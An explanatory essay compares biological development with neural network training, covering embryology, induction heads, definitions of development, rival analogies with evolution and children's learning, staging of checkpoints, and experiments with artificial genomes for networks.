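# Differences between biological development and the training of neural networks

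## How an embryo develops and how a neural network is trained

Development is the set of changes by which an organism takes form. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce its errors on a set of data. The two processes have little in common physically, but researchers who study how structure forms inside networks during training now speak of stages, differentiation and critical periods, terms from the study of embryos and young brains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists "developmental interpretability" as one of the field's six research orientations. How useful the borrowed terms are depends on how similar the two processes are.

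### The embryo

Most animals start as a single cell, a fertilized egg. The textbook chapter *Development of Multicellular Organisms* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002) names four processes that build the embryo: cells multiply, specialize, interact with their neighbors and move. All four happen at once in different parts of the embryo. Every cell normally has the same genome, and a muscle cell differs from a neuron because it has different genes switched on.

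*Cell Movements and the Shaping of the Vertebrate Body* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002) follows the frog *Xenopus laevis* from the egg onward. The egg is just over a millimeter across, and its lower half already holds a different stock of messenger RNA (working copies of genes, from which cells make proteins) than its upper half. Cells that inherit the lower part will form the gut, and those that inherit the upper part will form the outer tissues. After the sperm enters, the egg's outer layer rotates slightly against its core, which determines where the animal's back will form. If an experimenter blocks this rotation, the egg still divides normally, but the embryo has no back structures.

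About an hour after fertilization, the egg begins to divide roughly once every thirty minutes, without gaining any mass. The first twelve or so rounds of division take seven hours and use almost entirely material that built up in the egg while it was still in the mother. The embryo begins to transcribe its own genes only after these rounds.

From here on, gene regulation controls much of development. Proteins called transcription factors bind to stretches of regulatory DNA and switch genes on or off at particular times and places. Most of these stretches are enhancers, which in mammals can act on a gene a million base pairs away (Levine, 2010, *Transcriptional Enhancers in Animal Development and Evolution*). Some of the genes that transcription factors control encode more transcription factors, and others encode signals to neighboring cells, so each pattern of gene activity leads to the next.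 As a result, cells differentiate, or change into specialized types. In the sea urchin, at least 15 cell types are present before the embryo begins to fold (Martik, Lyons and McClay, 2016, *Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins*). Differentiation lasts because cells retain a record of signals that their ancestors received.

The folding is called gastrulation. In the frog, cells move from the outside of a hollow ball to its inside and form three layers, which give rise to all later tissues. A small patch of tissue on the back side, the Organizer, coordinates the movement. It secretes proteins that block signals from the belly side, which leaves a gradient of signaling activity across the embryo. A molecule whose local concentration influences what a cell becomes is called a morphogen. In the classic demonstration of the Organizer, experimenters graft the patch to a new position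 in a second embryo, which then starts gastrulation at two sites and grows into conjoined twins. Later in development, a sheet of cells along the back thickens, rolls up and pinches off as the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

Nothing in the embryo directs the whole. Each cell responds to its own copy of the genome, its history and its immediate surroundings.

### The network

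A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose its architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect, and a random number generator sets the starting weights. The network's outputs are meaningless at first. Training then repeats a short cycle thousands or millions of times.

The cycle opens with a batch, a small sample of the training data. The network processes the batch, and the software condenses its errors into a single number, the loss. For a batch of n examples z₁, …, zₙ the loss is an average,

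L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, w),

where w stands for all the weights together and ℓ for the error on one example. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. Its error on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6.

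The software next computes the gradient ∇L, in one backward pass through the layers. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Every weight then takes a small step the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)).

Here w(t) is the set of weights after t updates, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose there is a single weight w, currently 1, and the loss is (w − 3)². The gradient is −4, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Training a large model applies the same rule to billions of weights at once. Each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all the data, so an individual step can increase the overall loss. In ordinary training the number of weights stays the same throughout.

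Engineers control these updates through optimizer settings, which include the learning rate, usually varied over the run according to a schedule; the batch size; and weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

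During training, researchers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints. For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saved 30 checkpoints of each model they trained on a billion tokens, closely spaced at first and further apart later. Researchers can also restart a network from the same checkpoint as often as they like and change one thing each time, which no embryologist can do with an embryo. Barez and colleagues call this a forked run.

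### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Much of the developmental vocabulary comes from work on one small mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another.

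The induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head in different layers, which together continue a repeated sequence. In the sequence A B C A B, a head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it, so the position of C now records that B preceded it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the final B to this record, attends to C, and raises the probability that C comes next. This works for any tokens, even random ones. The name comes from inductive reasoning, not from embryonic induction, in which signals from one tissue change the fate of another.

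*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tracked 34 transformers over training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly during a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss showed a small bump. Because this timing is only weak evidence of cause, the paper also reports interventions. Removing the heads from small trained models sharply reduced the ability. Changing the architecture so that the heads could form within a single layer gave the ability to one-layer models, which otherwise never acquire it, and made the transition happen earlier in deeper models. For large models, the evidence that these heads supply most of the ability was only correlational.

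When the circuit forms depends on what one counts. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs,

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where U is the number of updates before induction heads appear, B the number of passages in a batch and C the length of each passage in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the event near update 2,800 for batches of 16 and near update 780 for batches of 512. Counted in tokens, the order flips: about 46 million for the small batches and about 407 million for the large ones. A statement that one network reached a stage "earlier" than another therefore needs a unit.

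### Biologists disagree about what development is

Biologists have no agreed definition of development that could be used to check whether neural network training qualifies. In *Defining “Development”* (2016), Pradeu, Laplane and colleagues asked contributors to a special issue of a developmental biology series about defining the term. Of the 24 who answered, 13 saw no need for a definition in their own work and 11 did. They also disagreed about whether the concept includes regeneration, aging and increasing complexity. Pradeu and colleagues concede that the sample is small, but their reading of the literature also suggests that biologists lack a shared definition.

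Skeptics of a general definition of development have a reasonable case. Biologists can experiment on sea urchins without one, and development covers such varied processes that any definition will have exceptions. Pradeu and colleagues still favor defining the word, mainly because it influences research even when nobody defines it. For example, the unstated idea that development only builds almost certainly slowed research on the role of cell death. Their argument is stronger when another field borrows the word.

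Their paper tabulates seven definitions from the literature, each with its difficulties. The last column below applies them to training.

| Development is … | Difficulty within biology | Does training qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| the process by which one cell gives rise to a complex multicellular organism | leaves out regeneration, single-celled organisms and much asexual reproduction | No |
| the elaboration of a new individual form | "new" and "form" are hard to define | Only if a pattern of weights counts as a form |
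| change of biological form through time | hard to separate from metabolism | Only without the word "biological" |
| change of organization over the life cycle | takes in too many phenomena | Organization changes, but there is no life cycle |
| the readout of gene networks encoded in the genome | ignores hormones, mechanical forces and environment | No |
| an irreversible increase of complexity | some animals become simpler | For stretches of a run at most |
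| a narrowing of possible outcomes, with more levels of organization | depends on the level considered | The narrowing, yes; the levels are debatable |

Training a neural network does not meet the two definitions of development that mention cells or genomes. It meets the next easiest definitions only if we interpret a word in them more loosely. If a definition that biologists already find too broad also covers training, that is only weak evidence that training is a form of development.

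There is evidence about the last two conditions. Complexity in a network can rise and then fall. Barez and colleagues describe small synthetic setups in which a model acquires the ability to learn from its context, then loses that ability while the loss is still going down. But not all animals meet the irreversibility condition either. *There Are No Intermediate Stages* (Bich and Skillings, 2024) cites parasitic barnacles whose larva injects a few poorly differentiated cells into a crab. The adult grows from those cells and inherits none of the larva's organs. The paper also cites the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii*, which under stress turns from its adult form back into a polyp.

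The best evidence that training narrows the possible outcomes comes from experiments, reviewed by Barez and colleagues, in which copies of a network were trained separately from some point onward. Copies that separated early in training could end in quite different solutions, while copies that separated later tended to reach solutions with no barrier of high loss between them. Attention heads also start out interchangeable and take on distinct roles. This is the definition that training fits best, which may be because it was written to describe the infant brain rather than the egg, in a 2001 handbook chapter on brain development.

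The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* (2015) contrasts preformation, the view that complex form already exists in the embryo and merely unfolds, with epigenesis, the view that it arises through interactions among simpler parts. Training fits epigenesis, because a network's random starting weights contain no miniature of the trained network. According to the same entry, developmental biologists mostly explain structure and set function aside. Neural network researchers, by contrast, often identify a part, such as an induction head, by what it does.

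Bich and Skillings, drawing on the biologist Alessandro Minelli, note that development need not involve many cells, start from an egg or from any single cell, add complexity, or end at sexual maturity. A network's failure to match a textbook definition of development is therefore weak evidence that its training is something different. It is more useful to ask where an inference from embryo to network would go wrong, and there are five likely places. First, a network inherits no genome and has no obvious body plan, the arrangement of axes and parts that a large group of animals shares. Second, one loss, computed from the output of the whole network, drives the change in every weight, whereas cells in an embryo respond to many local signals. Third, people choose the data a network receives and its order. Fourth, optimizer settings affect how a network turns out, as surroundings affect an animal,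 but they do so by setting the rule for each update. Fifth, training has no adult form at which it must stop, so someone has to decide when to end it.

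## Which biological process training is compared with, and when a difference matters

Anyone who lists differences between training and development assumes that an embryo is the right thing to compare a network with. Some researchers instead compare training with evolution or a child's learning, which makes several of the differences shrink or disappear.

### The rival comparisons

The embryo comparison comes mainly from *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), a research proposal by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues. It proposed explaining trained networks the way developmental biologists explain an animal, by tracing the key steps from embryo to final form. Hoogland and colleagues expected these steps to be phase transitions, in which a network's internal structure changes abruptly, as when induction heads form. In a 2024 talk, *Probing the Developmental Landscape of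 Neural Networks*, Hoogland described networks as moving from a "pluripotent" state to a "differentiated" one. (A pluripotent cell can still become any cell type in the body.) The 2023 proposal also lists ways it could fail. For example, most structure might form gradually, or transitions might be so frequent that tracking them simplifies nothing.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, prefers to compare training with evolution. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Saphra criticizes researchers who examine only the finished network and invent a purpose for whatever they find. In animals, a trait may be a leftover that has lost its function, like the human tailbone. Quanta Magazine's interview with Saphra, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), includes an example from image classifiers, which develop neurons that respond strongly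 to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but performance improved when researchers prevented them from forming during training. Saphra grants that training is not literally evolution. The example is a good reason to study a network's history, but embryologists study an organism's history too, so it does little to favor the comparison with evolution over the one with development.

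Chris Olah's rough notes, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), make several comparisons. In one, the weights correspond to DNA. In others, the network is an organism, a brain, or an ecosystem in which features compete for niches. The notes mention embryology in a single sentence. These comparisons cannot all hold at once, since the weights are DNA in one and a body in another, but they don't need to be consistent because Olah offers them as speculative sources of ideas.

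Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, assign the roles differently. In their account, the research field evolves, because each year's papers vary, inherit methods from earlier papers and survive unequally. Development is everything that turns the written description of an algorithm, which corresponds to the genome, into a trained model. It therefore includes both writing the code and training.

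The comparison with children has been tested most directly. Infants learn in a known order what keeps one block resting on another. At 3 months they seem to expect any contact to be enough. At about 5 months they expect that the block must be on top, at 6.5 months they consider how far the blocks overlap, and at 12.5 months they consider the blocks' shape. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, trained a network to predict videos of blocks and measured its "surprise", a statistical score, at one possible and one impossible video for each rule. Over training, the gap between the two scores grew fastest for the contact rule and slowest for the shape rule, matching the infants' order.

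*The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023), a larger test by the same three researchers, did not find this match. It used many test videos for each rule, a different measure of surprise, and two further kinds of event. The network improved on the block rules at roughly the same rate, and it ended up second best at the shape rule, which infants learn last. It also never made an error that infants make at around 8 months, when they expect tall objects not to move if something hits them. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that infants pick up this bias as they start to move around and meet walls and furniture, an experience the network lacked. The 2023 result is the stronger evidence, because it covers more cases and because the speed at which a surprise gap grows only indirectly shows when a network learned a rule.

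Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combines two of these comparisons. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he places pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He reasons that models need trillions of words, far more than any person encounters, because they start from random weights, whereas evolution has already given a newborn's brain much of its wiring. This comparison is hard to test, since slow learning can count as the evolutionary part and fast learning as the human part.

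### How the choice changes the differences

| Feature of training | Compared with an embryo | Compared with evolution | Compared with a child's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inherited genome | A difference | The weights can stand in for DNA | A difference: a newborn's brain is already partly wired |
| One global loss | A difference: cells respond to local signals | A closer match: selection depends on how well whole organisms survive and reproduce | Unclear, because the brain's learning rules are not settled |
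| People choose the data | A small difference early on, when the embryo has little experience | A match for breeding, but not for wild populations | A large difference: children choose where to look and go |
| Settings fix the update rule | A difference: surroundings act on the embryo in other ways | A closer match: mutation rate and population size also govern change | Unclear |
| No fixed endpoint | A difference | No difference: evolution has none either | A small difference: people learn throughout life |

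Comparing training to evolution raises two problems that comparing it to embryonic development does not. Evolution requires a population whose members reproduce, while an ordinary training run changes a single network. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help, while the gradient is computed to reduce the loss. An embryo, like the network, is a single individual, and it does not change by selection among random variants.

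If the comparison is with a brain, another difference is Dale's principle, according to which each neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to. A unit in an artificial network can do both. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built networks that obey the principle. On a set of 20 cognitive tasks, these networks were as accurate as ordinary ones, but their connections were sparser and formed clearer modules. On these tasks, then, the difference mattered little for conclusions about accuracy but a good deal for conclusions about wiring.

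### How an analogy supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a way of laying out analogies that the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. One column lists facts about the familiar case (the source), and a second lists the corresponding facts about the less familiar case (the target). Known similarities form the positive analogy, and known differences form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and new conclusions come from these facts. For example, if an embryo has a feature and nobody knows whether networks have it too, the analogy is a reason to check whether they do.

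We cannot judge an analogy by counting similarities and subtracting differences. For example, the relation "has the same color as" between swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Hesse's own criteria concern how the facts within each column are connected. The similarities should be causally related to the feature one hopes to find in the target, and the target should not be known to lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modeled heat as a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The second criterion is hard to apply because a property can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another.

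In the philosopher Paul Bartha's 2010 account, which differences matter depends on the particular inference. First, the shared features must be clearly connected, within the source, to the further feature being inferred. If the connection is causal, the shared features must produce that further feature. Second, there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning that no feature the connection relies on is known to be missing from the target. All other differences can be ignored.

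Hoogland and colleagues write that every mouse is unique but its organs fit together in the same way, and they hope that separately trained networks will likewise share internal structures. Mice share a layout largely because of their inherited genome, which networks lack. This difference undermines the inference from mice to networks, though the conclusion may still be true. They also argue from physics, where very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition, and that argument does not depend on the comparison with mice.

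Bartha's standard can be relaxed when the conclusion is modest. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and asked whether pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal, but the list made the idea worth testing, and he asked only for a test. Much of the developmental vocabulary for networks could be defended in the same way, as a source of hypotheses, provided that someone then tests them.

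### Staging a chick and staging a checkpoint

Hours of incubation are a poor guide to how far a chick embryo has developed, because eggs put into an incubator together can differ widely with breed, size and freshness. Hamburger and Hamilton (1951), in *A Series of Normal Stages in the Development of the Chick Embryo*, found that a "6-day" embryo could be anywhere from just past stage 27 to stage 31 of their series, so they defined the stages by visible form. Their system, summarized in *Follow Me! A Tale of Avian Heart Development* (2020), has 46 stages, the last of which is the newly hatched chick. The earliest stages are identified by the shape of the primitive streak, a thickening that marks the embryo's axis. Stages 7 to 14 are identified by the number of somites, paired blocks of tissue along the back, and later stages by the limbs, feather buds and eyelids.

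Knowing an embryo's stage helps to predict how it will respond to an experiment. Stern explains in *Staging tables for avian embryos* (2018) that a tissue's ability to respond to a signal can change dramatically within a very short time. An experimenter who knows only the embryo's age may miss the effect altogether.

By analogy, a network's structure might be a better guide to its progress than the number of updates. Networks also vary in pace, since the number of updates before induction heads appear depends on the batch size. But the inference has other requirements, most importantly that structures appear in much the same order from run to run.

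There is good evidence that networks acquire abilities in a common order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analyzed more than 1,400 checkpoints of language models with three architectures. In all of them, predictions first followed the frequency of individual words, then of short word sequences, then of longer ones. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when models from four families reached fixed levels of accuracy on a set of tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between their orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. These results mostly concern behavior. Defining stages by structure requires a similar regularity in a network's internal parts, and the best candidate so far is induction heads, which appeared so regularly in the work of Olsson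 and colleagues.

Other abilities are less regular. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined language models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each, and found that some abilities appear suddenly and at unpredictable times, when a model learns a particular attention pattern. Earlier work had found that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the seed. An ability like this would make a poor marker. Hamburger and Hamilton had the same problem, because parts of the chick can develop out of step with one another. They dropped the markers that varied too much and used several others together. Irregular abilities therefore limit which markers can be used, but they don't rule out staging.

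The markers must also measure something other than elapsed time. Schürholt and Borth (2020), in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress of Neural Networks*, recovered the order of checkpoints in a run from the weights alone. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites later work that predicts a checkpoint's epoch, the number of passes it has made through the data, from a compressed description of its weights. The epoch is equivalent to an embryo's hours in the incubator, so predicting it is different from identifying a developmental stage. A useful stage would group networks that reached the same structure after different numbers of updates.

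Finally, the stage has to predict something that the number of updates does not. This is easy to check with forked runs. A researcher could train several checkpoints on the same new data and see whether two with the same structure but different numbers of updates respond more alike than two with the same number of updates but different structures.

Many of the differences between networks and embryos are irrelevant to this inference. It does not need:

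- a genome, since Hamburger and Hamilton classified embryos by their outward form, two years before the discovery of DNA's structure;
- cells or local signals, since a stage records what has formed and not what caused it;
- abrupt changes, since embryos that fall between two stages simply get a plus or minus sign;
- permanent structures, since the chick's first somite starts to disappear at stage 10 and drops out of the count;
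- a fixed endpoint, since an embryo with four pairs of somites is at stage 8 whether or not it ever hatches;
- new structures right up to the end, since the last chick stages have almost none and depend on the lengths of the beak and toes.

### A test for borrowed terms

Staging suggests an experiment that could fail, but other borrowed terms may only rename a known phenomenon, which can be hard to notice from inside a field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched their light for musical patterns, until quantum theory provided an entirely different explanation. An unproductive analogy can also become entrenched, according to the entry, as researchers produce data to fit it. Three questions help guard against this.

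It matters whether anyone stated the expectation before seeing the result, because developmental language can describe almost any result afterwards. For example, a sudden change can be called a new stage and a gradual one growth. The idea that networks learn physics in the same order as children failed in the 2023 test, but it was specific enough to be tested, which counts in favor of the comparison as a research tool.

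A biological term for a training result may be apt, but it is relabeling if ordinary learning theory, meaning what researchers already know about optimization, statistics and the structure of tasks, implied the same result. For example, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that models usually master a composite task after its component tasks. One could compare this to the evolution of the eye, which required light-sensitive cells first, but anyone would expect a network to learn the steps before the whole, even without knowing any biology.

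Did the expectation come from biology, or from mathematics used alongside it? This is often the hardest of the three to answer. Hoogland and colleagues rely on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, in which a learner assigns probabilities to all possible weights and revises them as data arrive. For a region of similar solutions, the theory gives a score called the free energy, approximately

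F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, L the loss in that region, and λ the learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's effective complexity. The learner favors the region with the lowest F. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.49 and λ = 30. The simple solution wins until n reaches about 20,000, and then the learner switches to the complex one.

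The theory therefore predicts distinct stages without referring to embryos. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these switches and the sudden changes in ordinary training is a conjecture. If experiments confirm the link, most of the credit should go to the mathematics. Embryology would deserve credit for an expectation that did not come from the mathematics. An example would be that a specialized part of a network keeps its role after a researcher moves it elsewhere in the network, as a committed cell does after a graft.

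## A network inherits no genome

A cat's egg grows into a cat and a dog's egg into a dog, mostly because the two cells contain different genomes. A neural network has no obvious counterpart to this inheritance. The case for treating that as an important difference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An organism starts from an inherited specification, which is much smaller than the organism it helps to build and which natural selection has shaped.
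2. A network starts from random weights.
3. Therefore, regularities in how organisms take form and regularities in how networks take form need different explanations.

Mice share a common layout largely because of their genome. Networks inherit no genome, so when separately trained networks resemble one another, the resemblance must come from something else, such as their data, architecture or update rule.

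### What a genome can specify

Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) uses this and similar cases to argue that most animal behavior comes from the genome and not from clever learning.

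Yet the genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador puts the human brain at 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

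which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022), in *Constructive connectomics*, compare less than a gigabyte of genome with at least 10 terabytes for the wiring of a mouse brain, and they stress that such figures are rough. Very small nervous systems have no bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and on the estimates in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), its genome could store the complete wiring table about 2,000 times over.

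In animals with large brains, the genome has to encode rules for wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. Kerstjens and colleagues propose a rule based on cell lineage. When a cell divides, its daughters tend to resemble it in gene activity and to stay close together, so the brain becomes a set of nested regions, each marked by the gene activity of its cells' common ancestor. A growing nerve fiber could reach a distant target by following these marks up the cells' family tree and down another branch, so the genome would not need to encode the route separately. In simulations on maps of gene activity in the mouse brain, fibers that followed this rule reached specific targets over long distances.

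### Candidates for a network's genome

A network starts with random weights. Engineers also supply an architecture, training code and a dataset, any of which might count as its genome.

| Candidate | Do earlier networks' makers hand it down? | Is it smaller than the trained network? | Has selection shaped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes, through researchers' choices |
| Starting weights | No | Only when written as a script and a seed | Only their overall scale |
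| Training code | Yes | Yes | Yes, through researchers' choices |
| Dataset | Often | No, usually far larger | Partly, through filtering |

*The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology* (Wang, 2020) assigns the architecture, much of the initialization and some optimizer settings to nature, and training to nurture. An architecture can carry skill by itself. In a 2019 experiment by Gaier and Ha, which Wang cites, a search over wiring patterns found networks that did their tasks without any training of the weights. Ordinary architectures are much less specific. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher, points out that the same transformer design can learn from text, audio or video. A genome limits the outcome more, since a dog's genome does not produce a cat in different surroundings.

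A genome needs to be more than a short description that expands into something large. It also has to contain information about what the finished thing can do, and the description of a network's starting weights lacks that information. In a network with 3 million weights at 32 bits each, the starting values occupy 9.6 × 10⁷ bits. Given the same software, a 5-kilobyte script (4 × 10⁴ bits) and its seed can regenerate them exactly, which is a 2,400-fold compression. But the values are noise. If the network is a language model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, it will initially give every token roughly equal probability, for a loss near ln 5,000 ≈ 8.5, which is no better than guessing. A different seed would produce different noise with about the same loss.

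The trained weights do contain such information, and *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* equates weights with DNA in one of its comparisons. It also likens genes to neurons and to features, the patterns that a network detects. Trained weights are a poor match for a genome because training produces them. They change at every update, while an embryo's DNA sequence stays almost the same as it develops.

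Training code is the closest match to a genome. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that trains and runs a game-playing agent, training to learning during a lifetime, and engineers to evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording make a similar comparison, but they think the hereditary material is more complicated than the code or the text of a paper, and they do not specify what it is. They also explain how an inherited description can stay short. The genome does not specify every blood vessel, because vessels grow in response to signals from tissues that need oxygen. Similarly, the gradient adjusts a network's weights, so a programmer does not specify each one.

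The training code specifies how a network learns but little of what it learns. The same program can produce a model of English or of Chinese, depending on the data. Code is a reasonable counterpart to whatever in the genome gives a brain its ability to learn, but not to whatever gives a deer mouse its inborn way of digging a burrow.

Most of the information that determines a trained network comes from its dataset, which is far too large to be a genome. Patel gives the example of Meta's language model Llama 3, whose 70-billion-weight version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 0.07 bits of weights per token. Writing down a token takes more than ten bits, so the dataset is over a hundred times as large as the network. The code, seed and dataset together completely specify the trained weights, at least if the hardware and software behave identically each time, but this specification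 is larger than the weights themselves. This kind of training compresses a large amount of text into a smaller set of weights, unlike the development of an embryo, which builds a large body from a small specification.

### Networks with an artificial genome

To see what difference a genome makes, Shuvaev and colleagues built one for a network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The network had 636,010 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). Its genome consisted of three much smaller networks with 1,973 parameters in total. Each neuron in the large network had a ten-digit binary label, and a small network calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels.

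In each round, the team trained the large network briefly on digits, then trained the small networks to reproduce its weights. The large network began the next round with the reproduced weights, errors included. After 500 rounds, a freshly generated network classified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. A randomly initialized network gets 10% right, and a fully trained one about 98%. The genome compressed the large network's weights 322-fold, and a smaller genome with 613 parameters reached 79%.

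Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, although the shuffled network then learned much faster than one with an ordinary random start. So the distribution of weight values helped with learning, but the original network's accuracy depended on their arrangement.

Reaching 94% took 500 rounds of 10,000 images each, or about 83 passes through the training set. The genome accumulated what was learned in those passes, and each new network could start from there. This is a fair model of innate ability, since a spider born ready to hunt also depends on a long history of selection among its ancestors.

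The method also worked on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten categories, a generated network with 92-fold compression started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. It started further along the same learning curve but did not learn faster from there. Shuvaev and colleagues also compressed a network of 3.3 million parameters that played the video game *BeamRider*. With 492-fold compression, the generated network played almost as well as the original from its first game. That genome takes up a few hundred thousand bits, several times as much as the 5-kilobyte script that regenerates random weights for a network of similar size, but it produces a network that can already play.

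Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that the bottleneck would filter out details and keep what is generally useful. In their first test, however, a network that started from the digit genome learned Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights. They suspect that both tasks are too simple to require general features of images. A genome from CIFAR-10 helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although it contained 92 times fewer values. When they transferred only the first layer, the genome worked better than direct copying, and the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. An inherited specification can therefore be too specific to its original task, and the benefit of compression depends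 on the task and the layer.

Unlike in evolution, what the large network learns feeds straight back into its genome, as if children inherited their parents' acquired skills. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. However, the idea does not depend on this feedback. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used an evolutionary search to adjust only the connection probabilities between cell types. The resulting networks had some innate control of movement.

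A compressed specification also affects a network's structure. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of one module for tasks that require memory, such as reporting whether the last n digits of a binary sequence contain an odd number of ones. They either trained the connections between modules directly or had a small network generate them. Generating the connections left far fewer parameters to train when the modules were large. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, this advantage was limited, but the generated connections withstood random disturbances better.

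In the examples that Hamidi and colleagues show for the odd-or-even task, the directly trained connections bore no resemblance from one pair of modules to the next, while the generated connections were very similar. The task was the same, so the repetition came from the compressed specification, which supports the argument from the genome. These experiments also show that networks can have genomes. Most networks lack one because of how people usually train them.

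### Whether training corresponds to evolution

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, accept that a network starts without a genome. They reject the common description of the genome as a blueprint, because no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the body. They compare it instead to the compressed layer of a variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder reduces an image to a small set of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. After training on pictures of horses, the decoder can produce pictures of new horses from new values of the numbers.

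In their account, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the compressed layer, and development is the decoder. Training, which adjusts the weights, therefore corresponds to evolution, and development corresponds to a finished model generating an image. If this comparison is right, stages in training resemble episodes in the history of a lineage, and researchers shouldn't describe them in the terms of embryology.

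Mitchell and Cheney point out that their analogy has limits. A new model starts with random weights and has to learn its compressed representation from data, whereas each new animal inherits one. Embryos also have to build their own decoders, because each new type of cell changes which parts of the genome are active.

Zador thinks that training covers both what animals acquire through evolution and what they learn in a lifetime. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as "supervised learning," the standard term for training on labeled examples. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution," a practical way to reach a starting point that evolution reached by other means. Patel objects that pretraining fills a model with knowledge, whereas evolution must have found a way to learn, because the genome is too small to store the strengths of the brain's connections.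 Karpathy answers that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits that let a model learn from the text in its context window.

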